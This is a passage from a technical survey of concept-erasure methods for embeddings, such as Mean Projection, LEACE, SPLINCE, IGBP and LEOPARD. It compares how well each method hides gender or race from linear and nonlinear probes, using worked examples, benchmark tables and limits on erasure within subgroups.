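Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already proposed the simplest eraser that meets the condition. Their Mean Projection takes the difference $\delta$ between the two group means and deletes it with an orthogonal projection:

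$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot \delta}{\delta \cdot \delta}\,\delta.$$

The two means differed by exactly $\delta$, so they are now equal. For more than two groups, one deletes all the differences between means.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the method with INLP on the GloVe vectors and gender labels from *Null It Out*. For the neighbour counts below, they compared each word's three nearest neighbours before and after the edit. The last four rows give INLP's results after all 35 rounds. WEAT scores should be near zero.

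| | Unedited | Mean Projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, two groups | 100% | 50.6% | 50.5% (14 rounds) |
| Linear accuracy, with neutral words | 100% | 34% | 35% (12 rounds) |
| Neighbours changed, 40 random words | – | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Neighbours changed, 22 first names | – | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
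| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

A single projection stopped linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as a dozen rounds of INLP, and it changed the rest of the embedding much less. Where it changed the neighbours of first names, more than half of the new neighbours were other first names, some of the opposite gender, as one would hope. The new neighbours after INLP were mostly words that were not ordinary first names.

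INLP seems to do best on SimLex-999 and on two of the three WEAT tests, but random deletions after Mean Projection have much the same effect as INLP's later rounds. INLP's SimLex score rose mainly between the 8th and 14th rounds, when linear accuracy had already fallen almost to chance. Mean Projection followed by 34 random deletions reached an average of 0.478, close to INLP's 0.489. Random deletions alone reached 0.447, so nearly two thirds of INLP's improvement requires no removal of gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues drew the random directions in proportion to the variance of the data, which made dominant directions more likely to be removed.

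On WEAT, by contrast, random deletions alone slightly raised the scores in most cases, but random deletions after Mean Projection lowered them to about INLP's level for career and family and to near zero for science and arts. A low WEAT score therefore requires removing gender first. Two erasers that delete different numbers of dimensions are comparable on either measure only after random deletions are added to the one that deletes fewer.

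### What equal means cost

This kind of edit can remove occupational meaning along with gender. In the toy example, "nurse" is at $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and "engineer" is at $(-0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. If these are the only two words in their groups, the mean difference is nurse − engineer, or $(1.2,\,0.8,\,-0.8)$. Hard debiasing left the two words at right angles to each other, with their occupational meaning intact and their gender easy to infer. Mean Projection deletes the mean difference, which makes gender impossible to infer but sends both words to the same vector, $(0,\,0.4,\,0.4)$. Any other eraser that meets the condition also makes the two words identical, because it must send nurse − engineer to zero.

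Larger groups weaken the effect but don't remove it. Suppose we add "nanny" at $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and "mechanic" at $(-0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$. The mean difference is then $(1.4,\,0.7,\,-0.7)$. After we delete this direction, the closest word to "nurse" is "mechanic", with a cosine of 0.998, compared with 0.89 for "nanny". Three dimensions can encode little else that nurses and nannies share. The damage is usually milder in 300 dimensions, as the 8 changed neighbours out of 120 suggest. But the distinction between care work and technical work still shrinks wherever it coincides with the mean difference.

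Another weakness is that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe a version that instead uses Tukey medians, points that lie deep inside a group from every side. With this version, every linear classifier, including one chosen for accuracy, must make a minimum number of errors, but that number is small. For 7,500 words per group in 300 dimensions, it is 25 errors among 15,000 words. They prove that for some data sets no single deletion can force more errors than that. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions, so they recommend the ordinary mean.

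### Spectral Attribute Removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, arrived at nearly the same edit using covariance. Their method, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), applies a singular value decomposition to $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to rank the directions of the embedding by how strongly they covary with the attribute, then removes the top $k$ with an orthogonal projection. The resulting vectors are linearly guarded if $k$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, but a smaller $k$ leaves some covariance and loses the guarantee. When there are two groups and the label is a single number, SAL is identical to Mean Projection.

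On the GloVe vectors, deleting one direction left linear accuracy at 100%, and deleting a second reduced it to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for two groups, so the vectors were probably not centred. Without centring, the columns of the matrix are proportional to the two group means, so the strongest direction is close to what the means have in common, and only the second captures their difference. Subtracting the overall mean before applying SAL prevents it from deleting a direction that has nothing to do with the attribute.

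These methods have the practical advantage of being fast. SAL took 0.03 seconds to fit the word vectors, while INLP took 50 seconds. For BERT vectors of biographies, SAL took 0.35 seconds and INLP took 35 minutes. SAL also works better with few labels. When Shao and colleagues fitted the erasers on 5,000 labelled tweets, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier stayed at 76% with SAL and fell to 57% with INLP.

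### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

Mean Projection and SAL use orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point of the subspace they keep. But the condition $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ fixes only the nullspace of $P$, not its range, the subspace in which the edited vectors end up. LEACE (Least-squares Concept Erasure) chooses the range that minimises the average squared change over the data.

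To derive it, we assume the vectors have mean zero. Each coordinate of the edited vector is a linear function of $x$, and guardedness requires it to be uncorrelated with the attribute. The best replacement for a coordinate $x_i$ is therefore the uncorrelated linear function with the smallest average squared distance from $x_i$.

Whitening makes this function easy to find. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors and $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. The coordinates of $u = Wx$ all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so the average square of a linear function $a \cdot u$ is simply $\|a\|^2$. The function is uncorrelated with the attribute if $a$ is orthogonal to the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Finding the closest permitted function has become an ordinary orthogonal projection of $a$. Doing this for all coordinates amounts to whitening the vectors, deleting the directions $W\Sigma_{XZ}$,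 and undoing the whitening:

$$x' = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, pseudoinverses replace the inverses. The derivation solves each coordinate separately, so the same map is optimal for any weighting of the coordinates.

For two groups the formula simplifies. Let $r = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is proportional to the weights of a linear regression that predicts the attribute. Then

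$$x' = x - \frac{r \cdot (x-\mu)}{r \cdot \delta}\,\delta.$$

LEACE measures the attribute with the regression weights $r$ and subtracts along the mean difference $\delta$. Mean Projection uses $\delta$ for both steps. A round of INLP with linear regression uses $r$ for both, so the means still differ afterward unless $r$ and $\delta$ are parallel.

### A worked example

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and that only $x_1$ is correlated with the attribute. The direction to delete is $(1, 0)$, so the orthogonal projection sets $x_1$ to zero. The resulting mean squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 1.

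In LEACE, whitening turns the direction $(1,0)$ into $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$, after scaling to length 1. The component of a whitened vector along it is $(x_1 - 0.8x_2)/0.6$. Unwhitening turns the direction back into $(0.6,\,0)$. LEACE therefore subtracts $(x_1 - 0.8x_2,\; 0)$, and the result is

$$(x_1,\,x_2) \;\mapsto\; (0.8\,x_2,\; x_2).$$

The first coordinate is now the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$, which has no covariance with the attribute. The mean squared change is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

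This map is an oblique projection. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but the change it makes is not at right angles to the subspace where the vectors land. It is better than the orthogonal projection only on average. For example, the orthogonal projection leaves the vector $(0,1)$ unchanged, while LEACE moves it to $(0.8,\,1)$, making it 28% longer. Such vectors are rare in data with a correlation of 0.8.

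An orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector, but LEACE can. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew longer until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one. Both matrices delete the mean differences, so any weighted average of them does too and keeps LEACE's guarantee.

On BERT vectors of biographies, LEACE was the only method that reduced logistic regression to chance accuracy with a small edit, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster than R-LACE. LEACE's advantage over INLP was larger for parts of speech, an attribute with 18 values. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left accuracy above that of a constant guess. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiments with two one-step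 methods, LEACE and Mean Projection.

LEACE has to estimate more from the data than Mean Projection does. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, compared with 768 for the mean difference. Errors in the covariance estimate make the edit larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds on the fitted sample because the map removes the estimated mean difference regardless.

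If the attribute of every example is known when the edit is applied, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make a smaller change. It subtracts each group's mean and adds back the overall mean. In the worked example, if $x_1$ had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute, the mean squared change would be 0.25 instead of 0.36. But many systems don't have the attribute of each new person, and their operators may not be allowed to ask for it.

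### Preserving a task label with SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the vectors close to the originals regardless of the task they will be used for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which sets the covariance with the attribute to zero and also keeps the covariance with a chosen task label, such as a person's profession, exactly the same. Among all maps that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the vectors least on average.

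SPLINCE again works on whitened vectors, where one direction represents the covariance with the attribute and another the covariance with the task label. It maps the attribute direction to zero and leaves the task direction and everything orthogonal to both unchanged. LEACE also maps the attribute direction to zero, but it shortens the task direction unless the two directions are orthogonal, in which case the methods are identical. The closer the two directions are, the more of the covariance with the task label LEACE removes, and if they coincide, it removes all of it.

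Suppose that in the worked example the task label has the same covariance with $x_1$ as with $x_2$. SPLINCE then maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, which preserves both covariances. The mean squared change is 0.40, slightly more than the 0.36 of LEACE. This change grows steeply as the task direction approaches the attribute direction. If the label has a covariance of 0.5 with $x_1$ but only 0.1 with $x_2$, SPLINCE replaces $x_1$ with $5x_2$, and the mean squared change is 18. If the two directions coincide, no map can remove the covariance with the attribute and preserve the covariance with the task label.

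### Same nullspace, same predictions

In the example, all three erasers return vectors that depend only on $x_2$:

| Eraser | Edited vector | Mean squared change | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Projection, SAL | $(0,\,x_2)$ | 1 | Everything orthogonal to the mean difference |
| LEACE | $(0.8x_2,\,x_2)$ | 0.36 | Closeness to the original vectors, on average |
| SPLINCE | $(x_2,\,x_2)$ | 0.40 | Covariance with the task label |

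So none of them contains more information than the others. Holstege and colleagues prove in general that if two erasers have the same nullspace, a linear model refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions from either set of edited vectors. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set into the other, so linear models can make the same predictions from both, and fitting on either set finds the same best predictor.

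Regularisation breaks the tie because it penalises large weights, and the weights depend on the range. To predict $c\,x_2$ from the orthogonal projection, a model needs the weight $c$ on the second coordinate, so a penalty on squared weights is $c^2$. After LEACE or SPLINCE, the model can use both coordinates, which reduces the penalty to $c^2/1.64$ for LEACE and $c^2/2$ for SPLINCE. A regularised model will therefore rely more on $x_2$ after SPLINCE. The range matters even more if nobody refits the model, as with the later layers of a finished language model, or if the application compares the vectors by cosine.

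Mean Projection is therefore as good as the more elaborate methods for someone who retrains an unregularised linear classifier, and the predictive power the classifier loses depends only on the deleted directions. To measure this loss in advance, Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compute how much better than a constant guess a probe predicts the task before and after LEACE erases the attribute, and take the relative drop. In the example where the task label is equally related to both coordinates, a linear regression loses 10% of the variance it could explain. It loses the same 10% after SPLINCE, even though SPLINCE preserves both covariances, because two copies of $x_2$ predict the label no better than one.

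## Recovery by nonlinear probes

Mean Projection, SAL and LEACE give the groups the same average vector, so no linear predictor of the group can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. The groups can still differ in other ways, and a probe with curved boundaries can use those differences to tell them apart.

### Equal means, different groups

Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate, $x$. Half of group A lies at −2 and half at 2, while half of group B lies at −0.5 and half at 0.5. Both means are zero, so the coordinate already satisfies linear guardedness, and LEACE would leave it unchanged. Yet the rule "A if $|x| > 1$" classifies everyone correctly. A single threshold can also do fairly well, because linear guardedness limits linear predictors only under convex losses, and classification error is not convex. If the groups are equally large, "A if $x > 1$" misclassifies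 only the members of A at −2 and is right 75% of the time.

Nonlinear probes succeed here by computing new features. If a linear probe receives $x^2$ as well as $x$, the mean of group A becomes $(0,\,4)$ and that of group B $(0,\,0.25)$, and a threshold on the second number separates the groups. A neural network learns such features from data. A kernel classifier has them built in, because a kernel is a function that returns the dot product of two inputs' features without computing the features themselves. For single numbers, one example is

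$$(xy+1)^2 = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y), \qquad \phi(x) = (1,\ \sqrt2\,x,\ x^2).$$

The RBF kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$, corresponds to infinitely many features. The parameter $\gamma$ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar.

### What nonlinear probes recover after linear erasure

After INLP, a small neural network could still recover gender from the GloVe vectors in *Null It Out* with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that the accuracy was 81.6% after Mean Projection, so removing dozens more directions with INLP gave no additional protection against this kind of probe.

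In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested INLP and R-LACE on the same words and on biographies encoded by the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Their probes were a support vector machine with an RBF kernel for the words and a neural network with two hidden layers for the biographies. Always giving the same answer would score about 50% on the words and 54% on the biographies.

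| Accuracy at predicting gender | Unedited | INLP | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | 100% | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| Biographies, BERT | 99.3% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Biographies, RoBERTa | 97.3% | 81.3% | 90.9% |

Probes could still find gender after linear erasure, but it was harder to extract, even where their accuracy barely fell. Iskander and colleagues also measured how much the vectors help to compress the list of gender labels, a score that reflects how hard the classifier is to learn as well as its final accuracy. For BERT, this score fell from 30.8 to 7.8 after INLP and to 13.3 after R-LACE.

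### A probe that fails

The 94.4% for words conflicts with an earlier result. In a footnote, *Null It Out* reports that an RBF-kernel classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used against hard debiasing, fell to chance on this data after INLP.

The kernel's settings are one possible explanation. If $\gamma$ is very small, an RBF classifier behaves almost like a linear one, so it would fail after any successful linear erasure. If $\gamma$ is very large, every vector resembles only itself and the classifier does not generalize to new words. The later INLP run may also have deleted fewer directions than the original, since its SimLex-999 score fell slightly, from 0.400 to 0.389, while the original's rose sharply.

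Anyone who tested the original vectors with only the RBF classifier would have concluded that gender was gone, even though a small neural network could still predict it. A failed probe shows only that one type of classifier, with particular settings and a particular amount of data, did not find the attribute. Testing several types makes a missed attribute less likely, but cannot prove that the attribute is gone.

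### Erasing in kernel space

If nonlinear probes are linear probes on additional features, one can try applying linear erasure to those features. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, using the game from R-LACE, in which a projection competes with a linear classifier. Both can be computed from dot products alone, which a kernel can supply. The computation required for the exact game grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, which limits it to a few hundred. They therefore computed a smaller set of approximate features for each vector, ran the linear game on those, and deleted one direction.

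This produces edited features, but an application needs an edited embedding. In the one-coordinate example, deleting the third feature turns $\phi(2) = (1,\ 2.83,\ 4)$ into $(1,\ 2.83,\ 0)$. No number has these features, because the second feature implies that the number is 2 and the third implies that its square is 0. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network to map each embedding to a new one whose features are as close as possible to the edited features. The method therefore uses a projection in feature space, but the network that a user applies to the embeddings is not a projection.

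After linear erasure, a kernel classifier could predict gender with more than 99% accuracy. Kernelized erasure prevented classifiers with the same kernel from recovering gender, but classifiers with other kernels still could. On the word vectors, Iskander and colleagues' RBF classifier reached 96.2% accuracy after kernelized erasure, slightly higher than after INLP.

A small example shows why protection against one kernel may not transfer to another. Let half of group A lie at −1 and half at 1. Let half of group B lie at 0, a quarter at $-\sqrt2$ and a quarter at $\sqrt2$. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so a classifier trained with a convex loss and the kernel $(xy+1)^2$ can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. But $(x^2-1)^2$ is 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, and a classifier with the kernel $(xy+1)^4$ can use that feature to separate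 the groups.

### Moving vectors to the decision boundary

Iskander and colleagues proposed Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), which does not fix the features in advance. It trains a neural network $f$ whose score is positive for one group, negative for the other, and zero where the network is undecided. It then moves each vector towards the boundary where the score is zero:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

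The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The size of the step depends on the score, so the vectors that reveal the attribute most clearly tend to move furthest. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, would tend to move these vectors least, because its gradient nearly vanishes for vectors that the network classifies with confidence.

In the first example, a small network can compute $f(x) = |x| - 1$ exactly. At $x = 2$ the score and slope are both 1, so the point moves to 1. At $x = 0.5$ the score is −0.5, and the point also moves to 1. The points at −2 and −0.5 both move to −1. The two groups are now identical, and the edited coordinate keeps the sign of the original. No linear map can do this, because a linear map can only rescale the coordinate or delete it.

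If $f$ is linear, the formula is the same as one round of INLP. If $f$ is a neural network, the step's direction varies from vector to vector, so IGBP as a whole is not a linear projection. The formula uses a linear approximation of the network near each vector, so a step can miss a curved boundary. A new network may also find another boundary, so the method repeats the procedure. Every future embedding must then pass through all the trained networks in order, which slows the system.

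IGBP reduced the recovery of gender much more than linear erasure did. The RBF classifier's accuracy on word vectors fell to 69.9%, and the two-layer network's accuracy on BERT biographies fell to 69.7%. Accuracy at predicting professions dropped only from 79.9% to 78.8%. However, both probes still predicted gender far better than a constant guess would, and IGBP offers no guarantee against other probes.

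### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to orthogonal projection but gave it a harder goal. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection after which the groups have the same distribution, not just the same mean. It measures the difference between two groups by their maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)],$$

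where $a$ and $a'$ are random members of one group, $b$ and $b'$ are random members of the other, and $k$ is a kernel. If members of the same group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group, the result is positive. With an RBF kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, in which case no probe of any type can tell the groups apart. In practice one can only estimate it from samples, so a small value does not prove that the distributions match.

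The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Training adjusts the projection to lower the discrepancy, and a final step rounds the result to an exact orthogonal projection. Saillenfest and Lemberger found it difficult to remove strong linear signals with this procedure alone. Their better version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE and then searches for further directions to delete.

Matching whole distributions with a projection can require deleting most of the space. For GloVe vectors, keeping 125 of 300 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender to 51.8%, with 50% for guessing. The correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The biographies lost more:

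| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All (unedited) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEACE would have deleted only one dimension here. The extra loss occurs because, as in the first example, a projection can prevent a probe from using the rule $|x| > 1$ only by deleting $x$ entirely, including its sign. IGBP keeps the sign.

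Saillenfest and Lemberger compared their method, LEOPARD, with two neural erasers, FaRM and KRaM, which spread out the vectors within each group. On tweets, both erasers reduced the accuracy of predicting race (inferred from dialect) to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions did worse on both, with 57.2% accuracy for race and 70.2% for sentiment.

On the biographies, which method erased gender better depended on the measure. Gender accuracy was 58.8% after FaRM and 54.1% after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, which favors LEOPARD. But encoding the gender labels with the help of the vectors took more bits after FaRM, which indicates better erasure.

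### Encoders that aim for independence

Other methods replace projection with a neural network, called an encoder, that maps each embedding to a new vector. The encoder is trained to make the new vectors statistically independent of the attribute. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses kernels to measure dependence, and for suitable kernels it is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

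Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti developed one such method, Obliviator. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe it in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Its encoder lowers the HSIC between the new vectors and the attribute while keeping the HSIC between the new and original vectors high. A supervised version also uses task labels, such as professions, to decide what to preserve. The method alternates between training the encoder and solving an eigenvalue problem, for up to 15 rounds.

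Simai and colleagues object to using HSIC to preserve information. Multiplying all the new vectors by a small nonzero number is reversible, so it loses no information, but it can bring the HSIC close to zero. A high HSIC therefore shows that the new vectors suit the chosen kernel, not that they retain the most information.

Their alternative is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the embedding from the code and the person's gender. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the HSIC between the code and gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code does not need to contain it. In the first example, the code could be the sign of $x$. The decoder would reconstruct every point by multiplying the sign by 2 for group A and by 0.5 for group B, and the code would contain no information about the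 group.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the code is independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect, then no probe can predict the attribute from the code, and no other independent code retains more information about the original embedding. The theorem's contribution is the second conclusion, since the first follows from the definition of independence. The theorem also assumes that the embedding combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it. This is unrealistic for biographies, because gender and profession are related.

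The theorem also does not show that training reaches these conditions, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge, and their tests show departures from both. They divided held-out tweets into 20 samples and tested each for dependence between code and race at the 5% level, so they would expect about one rejection by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample, no test rejected independence, but with 5,000, 13 did on one dataset and 10 on the other. Some dependence therefore remained, although it took thousands of examples to detect. In a separate experiment, they passed the final hidden states of a language model through the encoder and decoder without changing the attribute, and the reconstruction error alone made the model's text unusable.

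The practical results are still strong. On biographies encoded by BERT, three types of probe predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy was 73.3% to 75.4%. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, as they did for the competing methods.

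Their tests on tweets also show the risk of relying on one type of probe. On one dataset, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% from always guessing the same label, but a method that looks up the nearest training examples reached 57.3%.

The table compares results for BERT embeddings of biographies. The first three rows come from Iskander and colleagues, the fourth from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest from Simai and colleagues, who developed a competitor to Obliviator. The probes differ between papers, so only large differences are meaningful.

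| Method | Projection of the embedding? | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Yes, orthogonal | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| Kernelized erasure | No, only of its features | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| IGBP | No, only locally | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | Yes, orthogonal | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without task labels | No | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with task labels | No | about 56% | about 61% |
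| Conditional autoencoder | No | 54.3–56.8% | 73.3–75.4% |

### Does a strong probe find the attribute or rebuild it?

Some researchers doubt that nonlinear probes fairly test linear erasure. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied neural networks that predict the properties of molecules. He wanted to know how much their vectors encode about a molecule's geometry, as opposed to its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions). So he fitted a linear regression that predicts the vectors from composition and kept only the residuals, the part the regression could not explain.

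As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from the residuals. He expected the probes to fail, because average atomic mass depends only on composition, and he had removed that signal. A linear probe did fail, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about zero, but an ensemble of decision trees reached an $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on the model. He concluded that the trees had reconstructed the removed signal, and that nonlinear probes give inflated scores on such residuals. He recommends linear probes instead.

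Steier's advice suits his purpose. If a nonlinear probe can recover composition from the residuals, its success at predicting some other property may come from composition and not from geometry. But for someone who wants to hide an attribute, the same result is a leak. He attributes the recovery to nonlinear functions of composition that the linear regression left in the residuals. Likewise, in the first example, a probe that uses $|x|$ recovers the group from information that is still in the coordinate.

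A stronger version of the objection is that a probe can recover gender from information that people want to keep, such as profession. Suppose there are 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 engineers, 10 of them women. Any vectors that identify the profession let a probe guess gender correctly 90% of the time, even if they contain nothing else about gender. Simai and colleagues found a similar effect in prompts that they had labelled as toxic or harmless. After their method converted the model's hidden states, a probe still recovered the original label 77.1% of the time. The topic of the prompt alone predicted the label 71.4% of the time, so most of the probe's accuracy could have come from the topic.

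If a nonlinear probe predicts the attribute better than a constant guess on new examples, the vectors contain information about the attribute, and someone with a similar classifier and similar labels could extract it. The result does not show whether that information is a trace of the attribute itself or comes from something legitimate, such as a profession. It also does not show that a system receiving the vectors uses the attribute.

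Nonlinear leakage matters less if the vectors go only into a linear classifier, which is the intended use in *Null It Out*. But *LEACE* notes that even then, the probabilities from a multiclass logistic regression can leak the removed attribute to a second classifier that takes them as input, because the two classifiers together are no longer linear.

### Limits on perfect erasure

When the attribute is related to information worth keeping, no method can erase the attribute without losing some of that information. Suppose the edited vectors of the 200 nurses and engineers contain no information about gender. A system that predicts professions from them must then label the same share of women and men as nurses. If that share is half, it labels 50 of the 100 women as nurses although 90 are, and 50 of the 100 men although only 10 are. It therefore makes at least 40 mistakes in each group, so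 its accuracy is at most 60%, compared with a possible 100% before the edit. No other share gives a higher maximum.

This limit depends on how closely the attribute and the task are related in the data. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened the relationship between the attribute and one of three other quantities. As the relationship strengthened, the code retained less of that quantity but kept the other two almost perfectly. A neural network's accuracy at predicting the attribute from the code stayed at chance throughout.

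A different limit would apply even if the attribute were unrelated to everything else, because an eraser has to find the attribute before removing it. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect vectors against every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the vectors could contain an encrypted copy of the attribute that someone with the key could read. To anyone else, the copy would look like noise, so an eraser without the key could remove it only by deleting everything that looks similar.

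This argument concerns the worst case and is not a proof, and there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary embeddings to encrypt gender. Belrose and colleagues see a more realistic risk if developers build linear erasure into a network's training. Training might then produce a nonlinear encoding of the attribute that the eraser cannot detect. The conditional autoencoder theorem does not refute the conjecture, because it describes what a perfect code would achieve but does not show that any practical procedure can find one.

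## Recovery within subgroups when the attribute and the task are correlated

Linear guardedness across a whole dataset does not guarantee it within subgroups. Even if no linear classifier can predict gender across a set of biographies, one restricted to the nurses may still predict it. *Null It Out* described this limitation when it introduced INLP.

### How gender survives among nurses

The example from the previous section has 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 engineers, 10 of them women. Suppose each person's embedding has two coordinates. The first is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. Since most of the women are nurses, women average 0.8 on the first coordinate and men average −0.8. The difference between the two mean vectors is therefore $(1.6,\,2)$, which mixes profession with gender. LEACE deletes this direction by turning each vector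 $(t,\,g)$ into $(t-0.8g,\;0)$.

| | Original vector | First coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 90 female nurses | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 10 male nurses | (1, −1) | 1.8 |
| 90 male engineers | (−1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 10 female engineers | (−1, 1) | −1.8 |

Women and men now both average 0, so linear guardedness holds. But every male nurse is at 1.8 and every female nurse at 0.2, and the gap between male and female engineers is the same. Anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the edited vector.

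INLP fails differently on these data. If it uses linear regression, the first round deletes the second coordinate, so gender can no longer be recovered within a profession. The first coordinate still predicts gender, though, because guessing from profession is right 90% of the time. The next round therefore deletes that coordinate too, which removes profession and leaves no information in the embedding.

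*Null It Out* proposes a refinement that avoids this. In each round, it picks one profession at random and trains the classifier only on people in that profession. Among nurses the first coordinate is constant, so the classifier has to use the second. Deleting the second coordinate makes gender unpredictable within both professions, and the vectors still show who is a nurse.

The paper used this refinement in its experiments on biographies and tweets. The biographies cover 28 professions, so the 300 rounds for BERT vectors come to about eleven per profession. The tweet experiment varied how strongly race was correlated with sentiment. When both races had the same share of happy tweets, INLP lowered the accuracy of predicting sentiment from 76% to 75%. When one race wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that loss is welcome, since the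 classifier had probably reached 84% by using race as a clue. But removing only that clue should have left accuracy near 75%, so INLP must have removed information about sentiment as well.

### What the task label already reveals

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes two ways of inferring an attribute. Imputation uses only the task label, as when someone guesses that a nurse is a woman. The other way uses conditional leakage, which is the information the vectors carry about the attribute among people with the same label. Editing the vectors can reduce conditional leakage, but it cannot stop someone who knows the label from imputing the attribute.

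The paper's main case is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which is visible in the image, so the embedding may reveal a patient's treatment history. The dataset, CANDID-PTX, contains 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

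The diagnosis alone is therefore a good guide to whether a patient had a tube. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the two percentages, here $0.88 - 0.11 = 0.77$. If one ranks images by diagnosis alone and counts ties as half, the AUROC for detecting a tube is

$$\frac12 + \frac{|\beta|}{2} = 0.885.$$

The paper measures conditional leakage by giving the attacker the diagnosis and computing the AUROC only among images with the same diagnosis. A value of 0.5 means the attacker learned nothing from the vectors beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

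A simpler audit compares an attacker's accuracy on the whole dataset with the accuracy possible from the label alone. If the attacker does better, the vectors must leak something beyond the label. If it does worse, they may still leak, because the edit can hide the association between gender and the label but leave gender recoverable within each label, as LEACE did with the nurses. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* relies on this comparison. Its attacker predicted gender from encoded photographs of faces with 54.8% accuracy, less than the 58.0% possible from knowing only whether the person was smiling. This result does not establish the paper's conclusion that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does.

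### Why the two guarantees conflict

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if gender and profession are associated and the vectors still carry a linear signal about profession, gender cannot be hidden from linear predictors in the whole dataset and within each profession at once.

The proof needs only averages. Take any linear score of the edited vectors, and suppose it reveals nothing about gender within a profession. Male and female nurses then have the same average score, $a$, and male and female engineers have the same average score, $b$. If $\pi_1$ is the share of women who are nurses and $\pi_0$ the share of men who are, the average scores of women and men differ by

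$$\big(\pi_1 a + (1-\pi_1)b\big) - \big(\pi_0 a + (1-\pi_0)b\big) = (\pi_1-\pi_0)(a-b).$$

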